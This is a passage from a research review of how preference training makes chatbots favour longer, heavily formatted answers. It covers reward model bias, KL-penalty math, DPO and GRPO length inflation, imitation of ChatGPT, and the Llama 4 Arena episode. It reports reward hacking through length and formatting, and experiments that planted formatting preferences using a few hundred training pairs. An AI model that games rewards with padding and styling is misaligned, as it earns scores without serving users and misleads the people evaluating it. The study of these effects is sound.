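For the last column, the researchers scored sets of eight answers to the same prompt. A correlation of 0.72 means that length accounts for about half of the variation in reward (0.72² is about 0.52), even though length predicts only 56% of the votes. On WebGPT, the reward model was only six points more accurate than a rule of always picking the longer answer, which suggests that length made up so much of its score because the model had learned little else.

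Singhal and colleagues also tracked how confidently the reward model ranked each training pair during training. For most pairs, its confidence stayed near zero. When it was confident, it had usually ranked the longer answer higher, both in the pairs it got right and in those it got wrong. A small set of easy pairs therefore seems to have taught it a rule favoring longer answers that it then applied everywhere.

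The researchers removed pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so imbalanced data is not the only reason the model relies on length. The RLCD result also shows that a reward model can learn a strong preference for length without any human rater having expressed one.

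### A few hundred pairs can teach a taste for bold text

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how little data it takes to give a reward model a formatting preference. They started with about 71,600 pairs of answers and removed those containing the format they were testing, either bold text or lists. They then added pairs that were identical except that one answer had the format, and always marked that answer as preferred. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs for each format, again identical except for the formatting.

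| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Chose the answer with bold text | Chose the answer with a list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About 500 pairs, or 0.7% of the total, were enough to turn a reward model with no preference for lists into one that scored them higher more than three-quarters of the time.

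The same small number of natural votes would probably have a weaker effect. The planted pairs all pointed the same way, and the researchers had removed the ordinary pairs that might have contradicted them. Real raters choose the structured answer perhaps 60% of the time, so many of their votes contradict one another. The experiment does show that a reward model can learn a formatting rule from very few examples if nothing else in the data contradicts it. A small batch of annotations written under a guideline to reward clear structure might teach it such a rule.

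Reward models that other developers had released by 2024 already had strong formatting preferences. On the same kind of test pairs, FsfairX chose bold text 95.5% of the time and lists 68.5%. ArmoRM, which scores qualities such as helpfulness separately, chose bold text 98% of the time but lists only 50.5%, which is close to chance. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, chose bold text in 89.5% of pairs and lists in about 76%.

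No people voted on those test pairs, so Zhang and colleagues used existing data for human preferences. In about 50,000 Arena votes, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160, making the winners 20% longer. In AlpacaEval, an automatic test with GPT-4 as the judge, the averages were 325 and 239 words, a 36% difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 favours length, bold text and lists as people do, but more strongly, and that it also favours emoji and links, which people do not particularly favour. The comparison of strength is loose because people and GPT-4 judged different answers, but it agrees with the MultiPref data, where GPT-4 Turbo favoured length and structure more than experts did on the same pairs.

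### Where reward models depart from people

To test whether a reward model exaggerates people's preferences, researchers need people and the model to judge the same answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. A language model rewrote each answer to add more of one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Both versions had therefore been rewritten, and ideally they differed only in the feature being tested. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the study compared their majority verdicts with the choices of four reward models, all trained on a widely used collection of preference data from the AI company Skywork.

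The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs on vagueness and jargon, which is worse than chance. Across all five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. The reward models therefore tended to give higher scores to features that people slightly disliked on average, rather than just magnifying a human preference.

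The votes in the training data may explain this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Answers with technical terms may often come from a model with more knowledge of the subject, so raters could have been voting for the knowledge. A reward model trained only on the votes can learn to reward the jargon instead. Bharadwaj and colleagues varied jargon while trying to keep the content the same, so jargon in their test was no longer a sign of greater knowledge.

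With lists, by contrast, the reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time but disagreed with people in only about 15% of pairs, so the human majority must have chosen the list in roughly three-quarters of the pairs or more. Taking the majority of three people also exaggerates a preference. If each person independently chose the list two times in three, the majority would choose it 74% of the time. That individual preference would be close to the 65.5% in the Skywork data, where raters compared a structured answer with an unstructured one.

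This is some of the better evidence that people like lists for their own sake, since the rewriting was meant to keep the content constant. But it cannot show where that preference came from, because the participants who judged lists had all passed a qualification test for AI-related tasks and so had probably seen many chatbot answers.

Not all reward models favour length. *One Bias After Another* tested reward models on school-level maths problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. The researchers had a model pad solutions to at least two or three times their length without changing the answer.

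| Reward model | Chose the correct solution when it was concise | Chose the correct solution when it was verbose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The older DeBERTa model did far better when the correct solution was the long one, as expected from a length bias. The newer models that *One Bias After Another* tested tended to do better when the correct solution was the short one. Padding may be easier to recognise in a maths solution, which has a definite end, than in an answer about travel or health. Still, the result shows that training on preference pairs does not always produce a reward model that favours longer answers.

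### Why an accurate reward model still leads to overshoot

Suppose a developer has a perfect reward model, one that reproduces the raters' votes exactly. Preference training will still enlarge their preference, because of what the training maximises. Raheja and Pochhi give the standard objective for RLHF:

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

KL divergence measures how far the model's answers have moved from those the starting model would give. The number β (beta) sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. A low β lets the model change a lot to increase reward.

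Now imagine that the model can write only two kinds of answer, long and short, and at first writes each half the time. The reward model scores long answers higher by a gap g. If p is the share of long answers after training, the part of the objective that depends on p is:

p × g − β × [p × ln(p / 0.5) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / 0.5)]

The first term grows as the model writes more long answers. The second is the penalty for leaving the original half-and-half split. At the best value of p, a small further increase gains exactly as much reward as it costs in penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

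g = β × ln(p / (1 − p)), so p = sigmoid(g / β)

This is a special case of a general result. At the optimum, each answer's probability is its original probability times exp(reward / β), rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1.

If raters prefer the long answer 56% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model puts the reward gap at about 0.25. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.25 / 0.1), or about 12. Odds of 1 to 1 become 12 to 1, and about 92% of the model's answers are long. The result depends heavily on β:

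| β | Share of long answers after training |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 99% |

The model writes long answers as often as raters prefer them only when β is 1. At lower values it writes them far more often, even though the reward model has made no mistake. At β = 0.1, the 44% of votes for short answers barely affect the outcome, because the votes determine only the size of the reward gap between long and short answers, and the training objective then favours long answers on every prompt.

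The result also depends on how often the model wrote long answers before this training. If it had done so only 10% of the time, the same training would take it to about 57%. A habit from pretraining or from the example answers therefore persists in the final model, and training on raters' votes amplifies it.

Suppose answer lengths follow a bell curve and the reward rises by 0.25 for each standard deviation of extra length. By the same formula, training then moves the whole curve up by 0.25 / β standard deviations, which is 2.5 when β is 0.1. The average answer after training would be longer than 99% of the answers before training. The reward model was trained on few answers of that length, so its scores for them are partly extrapolated.

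The formula enlarges every difference in reward, including differences in accuracy. Training can still increase length and formatting more than accuracy because they are easier to change. A model can add another paragraph or a few bold phrases to almost any answer. But if it is very unlikely to produce the correct answer to a factual question, multiplying that probability by 12 still leaves it very low.

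These calculations describe an optimum that training may not reach, since developers often stop early. Reward scores also come on different scales, so a β of 0.1 may allow more change in one study than in another.

### How much of the gain was length?

Singhal and colleagues measured this enlargement. They trained models against their three reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and tested how much of the increase in reward came from longer answers. They sorted answers into groups by length, each 20 tokens wide, and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Answers in the same group differed by at most 20 tokens, so length could explain little of any gain within a group.

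| Dataset | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% |

In the WebGPT data, raters preferred the longer answer only 56% of the time, but the trained model wrote more than twice as much. Nearly all of its higher reward came from the added length. The Stack figure is probably higher because answers there were already close to the maximum length the researchers allowed, which left less reward to gain by writing more.

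The 2% is less exact than it looks because few WebGPT answers after training were as short as those before it, which left little to compare within each group. The researchers therefore repeated the training with a penalty three times as strong. The WebGPT answers then grew only to 120 tokens, as expected from the formula, and 15% of a much smaller gain came from something other than length. On the other two datasets, the stronger penalty made almost no difference to length. Like style control, the method also attributes any gain from useful extra content to length.

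In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone. The reward was highest for answers at a target length, such as 156 tokens on WebGPT, and fell as answers got longer or shorter than that. A panel of model judges then compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's. On WebGPT, the model trained on length won 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the one trained with the real reward model. On RLCD it won 64% against 63%, and on Stack 59% against 58%. The length reward did about as well as the one trained on preferences, even though it contained no information about what raters thought of the content.

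A length bias in the judges can be only part of the explanation. Singhal and colleagues also had the starting model write eight answers to each question and submitted the longest. On WebGPT, these answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length had evidently changed something besides length. The researchers suggest that the penalty for diverging from the starting model prevented repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

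### Direct preference optimisation has no reward model to blame

DPO has no separate reward model, which might seem to remove the problem. It doesn't, because DPO builds a reward into the assistant itself. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives the reward that the trained model's probabilities imply:

implied reward = β × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

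DPO adjusts the model until the chosen answer in each pair has a higher implied reward than the rejected one. The implied reward includes a term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when DPO compares two answers to the same prompt.

Length affects the implied reward because a model writes an answer one token at a time. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the logarithm of every token's probability by 0.02. The implied reward then rises by 100 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2 for a 100-token answer and by three times as much, 0.6, for a 300-token answer.

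If the longer answer won, DPO can fit the pair by making each of that answer's tokens a little more likely. If it lost, DPO can fit the pair just as easily by making them a little less likely. These effects would roughly cancel if long and short answers won equally often. But longer answers win somewhat more often in most datasets, so training encourages wordiness, as Raheja and Pochhi point out. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves mathematically that DPO is sensitive to length, and its corrected version produced answers 10–40% shorter. Another method, SimPO, divides the sum of each answer's token log-probabilities by the number of tokens.

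Summing over tokens does not fully explain why answers doubled in length in the experiment by Park and colleagues. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the HH-RLHF pairs and on Reddit summaries. The implied reward had little or no correlation with length for answers in the original datasets, but length explained 30–46% of its variation for answers the trained model had written. Those answers were longer and unlike any in the training data, so a developer who checked only the original pairs would have missed the bias.

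As the formula predicts, the models trained with a smaller β wrote longer answers. In one run on HH-RLHF, the model's answers grew to almost twice the length of the starting model's within the first tenth of the training data. Its win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge, peaked at about the same point, but its answers kept getting longer. A second model, trained with a penalty on length, improved more slowly but ended with a higher win rate and answers about half as long.

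Those results come from one small model of a kind that developers have since far surpassed. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of ways models earn reward without doing what developers intended, still lists length as a shortcut that persists across training methods, including DPO.

### Each new round starts from the last one

The enlargement compounds when developers train in rounds and measure each round's penalty from the latest model instead of the original one. If raters choose the long answer 51% of the time, the reward gap is 0.04. With β at 0.1 and training that reaches the optimum each round, the share of long answers rises from 50% to 60% after one round, 69% after two and 77% after three.

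Zhang and colleagues tested repeated rounds of training with a reward model in which they had planted preferences for bold text and lists. One version of the assistant went through a single round of DPO on 60,000 prompts. Another went through three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, writing new answers and resetting the starting point each time. After its first round, the second version used about as much bold text and as many lists as the first did after all 60,000 prompts, and it used much more of both in later rounds. PPO, in which the model writes new answers throughout training, also produced more formatting than the single round of DPO.

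The same study also used a reward model with no planted preference, trained on data from which the researchers had removed every formatted example. This reward model chose lists in 51% of test pairs and bold text in 57.5%. The researchers used it to train Llama 3 8B, a Meta model that already used a lot of bold text and lists, and Llama still ended up using more of both. Training may have enlarged a very small preference, or the reward model may have favoured something that tends to come with formatting, such as a more thorough answer.

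### Twice the length for no better answers

A more recent experiment tests whether the extra length is the price of better answers. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two Qwen3 models, which come from the Chinese company Alibaba, on prompts from Arena conversations. They used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, a reward model scores them, and the method converts each score into an advantage:

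advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The model then becomes more likely to write answers with a positive advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation can enlarge small preferences further. If a group had two answers, with rewards of 0.70 and 0.71, their advantages would be −1 and +1. Rewards of 0.20 and 0.90 would give the same advantages. When the answers to a prompt are about equally good, a tiny bonus for length can therefore count as much as a large difference in quality on another prompt.

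Li and colleagues compared standard GRPO with a version that shrinks the reward of longer answers:

new reward = reward / (1 + 0.33 × length / group's average length)

An answer of average length keeps about 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps about 60%. The longer answer needs a reward about 25% higher before the penalty to score the same. Because the formula multiplies the reward instead of subtracting a fixed amount per token, a model can't score well by giving very short, bad answers. Length is compared with other answers to the same prompt, so a question that calls for a long answer doesn't put the model at a disadvantage.

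The researchers tested the models on two automatic benchmarks, Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval:

| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, rescaled | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
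| Qwen3-4B, standard | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, rescaled | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

Standard training doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, and raised its score by 13 points. With the rescaled reward, the score rose by nearly 16 points and the answers barely lengthened, to 1,178 tokens. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, standard training nearly tripled the length on AlpacaEval and lowered the score.

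The two versions of each model learned from the same prompts and the same reward model, so the difference in length comes from how training used the reward. This experiment shows that most clearly of the group, because it separates the improvement in answers from the growth in length. Judging by the benchmarks, Qwen3-8B did not need another 1,165 tokens to provide whatever raters had wanted from the longer answers in their preference pairs.

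Li and colleagues also tracked the length of answers during training. Length rose throughout under the standard reward, but under the rescaled one it rose only while the answers were improving and fell once the improvement levelled off. They suggest that shorter answers may help the model learn, because the reward for a good answer is then spread over fewer unimportant tokens. The study does not include votes from people, who might still have picked the 2,343-token answers in a side-by-side comparison.

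## How did assistants from different developers come to share a style?

If every developer's preference training amplifies the same tastes, assistants from different companies could come to resemble one another without any copying. But developers also train on one another's output, reuse the same data and compete on the same leaderboard.

The assistants share a tendency to write structured answers, but they don't share a single layout. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell whether an answer came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. It was right 97% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. When the researchers hid the words and kept only the Markdown, a classifier was still right 73% of the time. Claude left out headers and bold text more often than the others did.

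Length may be more of a shared trend. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) reports that word counts rise sharply among models from 2026, and that length seems to depend on a model's generation, whereas other habits are specific to individual models.

### Copying ChatGPT

In March 2023, a month before launching Chatbot Arena, LMSYS spent about $300 training an open model, Vicuna, on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) mentions that the team converted the web pages back to Markdown, so the model could learn ChatGPT's formatting along with its words.

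Vicuna placed first among the nine open models in the first Arena ranking, which Chiang and colleagues published that May. It scored 1169, compared with 1008 for Alpaca, a model trained on short examples from an earlier OpenAI model. With that gap, Vicuna would win about 72% of votes between them. Both started from the same base model, LLaMA-13B, so the difference came from the later training. But Vicuna was also trained on longer texts and conversations with several turns, so its formatting may not be why it won.

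In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) measured what models copy through this kind of training. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models on ChatGPT answers from ShareGPT, Discord servers and a research dataset, then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. They also compared two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt to set a realistic upper limit on similarity.

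| Measure | LLaMA before | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

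By the end, the imitation model used lists and summaries almost as consistently as ChatGPT. The result for summaries is especially useful because there seems to be no direct evidence that raters like them. A model can evidently pick up the habit from another model's answers without raters preferring it.

Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Yet on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the larger LLaMA model's score fell from 20 to 15 after imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31. One imitation answer, about two machine learning algorithms, had ChatGPT's opening overview, list and closing summary but was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that workers without expertise or much time can miss such errors when an answer sounds confident and is well structured. But imitation can transfer knowledge that the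 examples cover. Training on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test raised the score to 27.

In a later experiment, Sun and colleagues found that the training examples can matter more than the base model. After they fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT, a classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They then trained two copies of a third base model, one on Llama's answers and one on Gemma's. The classifier told those copies apart 98.9% of the time.

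### Letting models write and judge the training data

A model can also pick up another assistant's style when its developer uses that assistant as a judge. In two preference datasets from late 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, GPT-4 compared the answers in place of people. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that this improved on low-quality human annotation, but that GPT-4 favors its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. Because GPT-4 also strongly favors bold text and lists, a model trained on its judgments could learn to format heavily even if GPT-4 wrote none of the answers.

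*Arena Learning* (2024) applied this principle in a simulated version of Chatbot Arena. Meta's Llama 3 70B judged battles between models, and the developers used the results to train an open model, WizardLM-β, over three rounds. They chose Llama partly because it was cheap and its rankings closely matched those from GPT-4 and from Arena's human voters. But a judge can rank models much as people do and still favor formatting more than people do, because better models may also format more.

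Data that developers buy as human work may also contain model prose. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimates that about 30% of crowd workers used a language model for a summarising task when nobody had told them whether they could. Asking them not to and disabling copy and paste roughly halved that share. This supports Schulman's suspicion about hired labellers, although these workers were writing text rather than rating it. Summaries contained fewer essential keywords when the researchers asked workers not to use models, so an employer who checks only quality has little reason to object to model use.

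Sun and colleagues describe training on model-written text as common practice for frontier models, but this does not mean that companies use one another's text. A company that trains on answers from its own earlier models will tend to preserve its own habits rather than adopt a rival's.

### Sharing data and annotators

Developers of open models also share preference data. Two collections from late 2024, Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, combine selected older datasets, some with human votes and some with model judgments. The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues compared with people were all trained on a Skywork collection. Developers who train assistants with those reward models will push their assistants in the same direction.

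Sharing prompts has a weaker effect than sharing answers or votes. Wang and colleagues took the prompts for HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, from ShareGPT and a similar collection, WildChat. But they did not use ChatGPT's answers, even as context for later turns. Instead, 17 other models wrote the answers, and paid annotators compared them. The reused prompts still influence the result, because requests for plans and explanations produce more lists than requests for stories.

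The largest companies need public data less. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists, some of them through outside vendors. If several companies use the same vendor, they may share its annotators and the way it trains them.

The NVIDIA data are weak evidence that vendors matter. Annotators managed by Scale AI usually judged one answer clearly better, while those managed by another company, Translated, more often saw little difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts, but also that Translated's annotators may have had easier prompts. Either way, the difference is in how strongly annotators expressed their preferences, not in whether they liked lists.

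### Written instructions

Companies could also converge on a style by telling their annotators to reward the same features, but published instructions differ. InstructGPT's instructions may have encouraged hedging, while those of two annotation projects from 2026 played down formatting.

NVIDIA's instructions told annotators of programming answers to consider whether the code had enough comments to be readable and followed established coding styles. All annotators had to justify each choice in one or two sentences. That could favour features that are easy to name, such as a missing step or a clear list, though this is speculation. The instructions also prohibited annotators from using language models, which would have been an easy way to write the justifications.

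The companies' rules for their own assistants also differ. Anthropic asks for less formatting than OpenAI does. Sun and colleagues found a matching difference in 2024 models. ChatGPT tended to add headers and bold key points, whereas Claude used plain lists. Those models predate the current rules, so the rules may partly describe habits the assistants already had.

Caoui attributes such differences to developers' choices after pretraining, including the instructions they give annotators. In the Arena data, answers from OpenAI's models became easier to read over time, while those from Anthropic's became more complex. OpenAI's and Google's answers also became more assertive, but Anthropic's changed little in this respect. Written instructions therefore explain the assistants' differences better than their similarities.

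Users limit how far a company can change its assistant's style. After OpenAI released GPT-5, it brought back GPT-4o because many users preferred the older model's style, even though GPT-5 was more intelligent.

### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Competition on Chatbot Arena gives developers a common target, regardless of their written policies. The clearest example is Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. The launch announcement, which Willison quoted, gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second on the leaderboard, but it was not the model that developers could download.

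After questions from users, the Arena team released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. In the statement that Willison quoted, the team said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, announced that it would add the public version, and promised to update its policies. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers in these battles as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. Surge AI reports that when someone asked the model what time it was, it replied with bulleted options, bold text and emoji. (Surge AI sells human annotation, so it has a commercial interest in criticising volunteer votes.)

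The public version ranked 32nd, while style control moved the experimental version only from second to fifth. If both rankings are a fair guide, length and formatting explain a small part of the gap between the two versions. Meta may also have changed the tone or made the answers more useful, and style control doesn't adjust for either. Ranks also exaggerate small gaps in score.

The public version was fairly strong by other measures. The *Llama 4 Maverick* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranks it 15th among the 101 models tracked at the time of release, using a capability score based on benchmarks.

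Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in an interview quoted by Willison that it had been relatively easy to tune a version of Maverick to top the leaderboard. He also argued that such rankings often reflect uses unlike those of ordinary people. Meta did not offer the experimental version for download. The episode is therefore good evidence that a leading developer could tailor a model to Arena voters, but weaker evidence that publicly released assistants got their style this way.

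### Private tests and training on Arena data

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private Meta models on the Arena in the period before Llama 4 launched, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. A developer could test several versions anonymously and publish only the score of the one it chose to release. Singh and colleagues, some of whom work for Cohere, a rival developer, argue that this inflates scores and favours the few companies that ran many private tests.

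Arena replied that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that it had published its testing policy in March 2024. It estimated that after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, choosing the best version inflates that version's score by about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to only about 51.6%.

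Even if the score is accurate, choosing a version by its votes can spread a style without anyone at the company intending it. Suppose a developer has five equally knowledgeable versions, and one writes longer answers with more lists. If voters favour these features, that version will probably score highest, and the developer will have a reason to release it.

Arena thinks it is good that the site helps developers find their best models. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objects that private testing encourages companies to game the ranking, and asks for the scores of their unreleased versions. Publishing those versions' answers too would show whether the winning versions usually gave longer or more formatted answers.

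Singh and colleagues tested the practice with two versions of Cohere's Aya Vision 32B. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. Some of that gap may be chance, because two identical copies of a smaller model differed by 17 points. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlapped.

Developers can also train on Arena data. A company that runs its own model for the site receives every prompt that visitors send to that model, though not necessarily their votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data. To see how useful this data could be, they fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and on MMLU,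 a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of examples from the Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while knowledge did not improve. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign that training on Arena data helps mainly with prompts like the Arena's own. Arena objects that the experiment does not support any claim about the real leaderboard, because a language model judged the answers instead of human voters.

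That objection is fair, and it matters especially for style because the judge, GPT-4o, may have rewarded formatting more than voters would. The reported results also don't show whether answers became longer or more structured, so the gain could have come from style, from better handling of typical Arena questions, or both. Singh and colleagues think companies probably do exploit their Arena data, but they infer this from the competitive stakes, not from the companies' training records.

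### What is known about the leading assistants

The evidence for copying is strongest for open models, because their developers often publish their training data. Vicuna learned from ChatGPT, and the source of UltraFeedback's verdicts is public. The better-documented influences on leading closed assistants are paid raters, companies' written policies and private tests on the Arena. No comparable public record shows that Claude, Gemini or Grok learned its formatting from ChatGPT.

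Sun and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in six models, the original five and Microsoft's Phi-4. They left out one model at a time, trained a classifier on the other five models' answers, and used it to test which of the five the left-out model most resembled. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. When they left out Claude or Gemini, it also tended to choose ChatGPT.

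That result may not be a sign of copying, because the classifier had to name one of the five models and could not answer "none of these". When the researchers left ChatGPT out of the options, the classifier attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, which Microsoft had trained on a large amount of model-written text. GPT-4o is older than Phi-4 and cannot have learned its style from it, so a match does not establish the direction of influence. The test can show that two assistants write alike, but not whether one copied the other or both learned from similar raters.

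## Have chatbots changed what raters expect?

In a retraining loop, developers train successive assistants on raters' votes while the raters' taste stays the same. In a taste loop, reading the assistants' answers also changes what raters like, and developers train the next assistant on votes that reflect the new taste. Chatbots have taught people to like the house style only if there is a taste loop.

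### A small model of the taste loop

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Let s be the share of an assistant's answers in the house style and p the reward gap in favour of that style. Each round of training starts from a model that uses the style half the time, with β at 0.2, so the formula from the section on preference training gives:

s = sigmoid(p / 0.2)

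Raters then read the new assistant's answers, and their preference in the next round becomes:

next p = 0.1 + c × (s − 0.5)

The 0.1 is the raters' original preference, which would give the house style 52.5% of votes, and c is how much exposure changes that preference. Exposure has no effect when c is zero. People come to like what they see often if c is positive, and tire of it if c is negative.

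| c | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Settles at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.4 | 62% | 56% | 59% | 58% | 58% |
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 0.4 | 62% | 68% | 70% | 71% | 72% |
| 1 | 62% | 75% | 85% | 91% | 94% |

When c is 0.4, the share settles because each step is about 40% as large as the one before. In general, one extra point of style in one round adds (c / 0.2) × s × (1 − s) points in the next. Since s × (1 − s) is never more than 0.25, the steps always shrink if c is below 0.8. Above that, they can grow until nearly every answer has the style.

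Length has no such limit. Suppose p is the preference for each standard deviation of extra length, and training makes the average answer p / 0.2 standard deviations longer than the starting model's. With p at 0.1 to start, the first increase is half a standard deviation. If p in each later round is 0.1 plus c for every standard deviation of increase so far, a c of 0.1 doubles the final increase to one standard deviation. If c is 0.2 or more, answers keep getting longer in every round. In practice, impatient readers and the cost of generating text would eventually stop the growth.

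A taste loop could be hard to notice in votes. When c is 0.4, the style's share of answers rises by ten points, but its share of votes in a direct comparison rises only from 52.5% to 54.7%.

Evidence that taste has changed has to come from the raters, not from increased formatting in assistants' answers, since repeated rounds of training can add formatting even when c is zero.

### Two length coefficients from Arena

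Arena's length coefficient was 0.249 in the August 2024 regression by LMSYS and 0.238 in the April 2025 tone study by Chen and colleagues. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival therefore had a 56.2% chance of winning in the first analysis and 55.9% in the second. The small difference suggests that voters' taste for length had hardly changed, but doesn't prove it.

But the later regression also included emoji and tone, and changing the inputs can shift the length coefficient. When LMSYS left out formatting, its coefficient rose from 0.249 to 0.267 on the same votes, a larger change than the one between the two years.

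The answers and questions had also changed. In Caoui's Arena data, the average answer grew from 563 tokens in mid-2024 to 995 in mid-2025, and the average number of bold passages rose from 6 to 18. Writing requests fell from 23% to 14% of English battles, while requests for practical guidance rose from 10% to 19%. Both coefficients use standardised gaps, so one unit may represent a different gap in each period.

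Longer answers could lower the coefficient even if no voter's taste changed. In the French votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed, an extra standard deviation of length went with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6% among longer ones. They measured the raw difference in tokens, whereas Arena uses a ratio, which corrects for some of this effect. If the extra words in newer models' answers were less useful, that could also hide a growing taste for length.

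Finally, many of the voters were probably different people, and the 2025 data do not link their votes across sessions. The two coefficients are therefore consistent with a stronger, weaker or unchanged taste for length.

### The same models, judged more harshly

A better test holds the models fixed. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million blind Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only pairs of models whose versions did not change, such as dated releases of GPT-4 and models with published weights.

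The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and the average share was 17.1%. Voters judged fourteen pairs often in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The share rose by 1.90 points a month within the same voter, and by 2.30 when the same voter judged the same pair, so new, stricter voters replacing lenient ones cannot explain all of the rise. The site identifies voters by network address, however, so one "voter" may be several people. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, which suggests they had formed their standards elsewhere. Meeting a strong model in one battle didn't make voters harsher in the next, so the change seems to be gradual.

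Harder questions are another possible cause. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu controlled for language, subject, difficulty and conversation length, the increase fell only to 1.57 points a month. It was 1.30 for easy one-question conversations in English. But the voting log contains no text, so it can't show whether questions became harder in ways that the difficulty labels missed.

This is good evidence that raters' expectations can rise while the product stays the same. It is little evidence about style, because we can't tell from a "both are bad" vote what was wrong with the answers. The voters may also have examined answers more closely rather than raised their standards.

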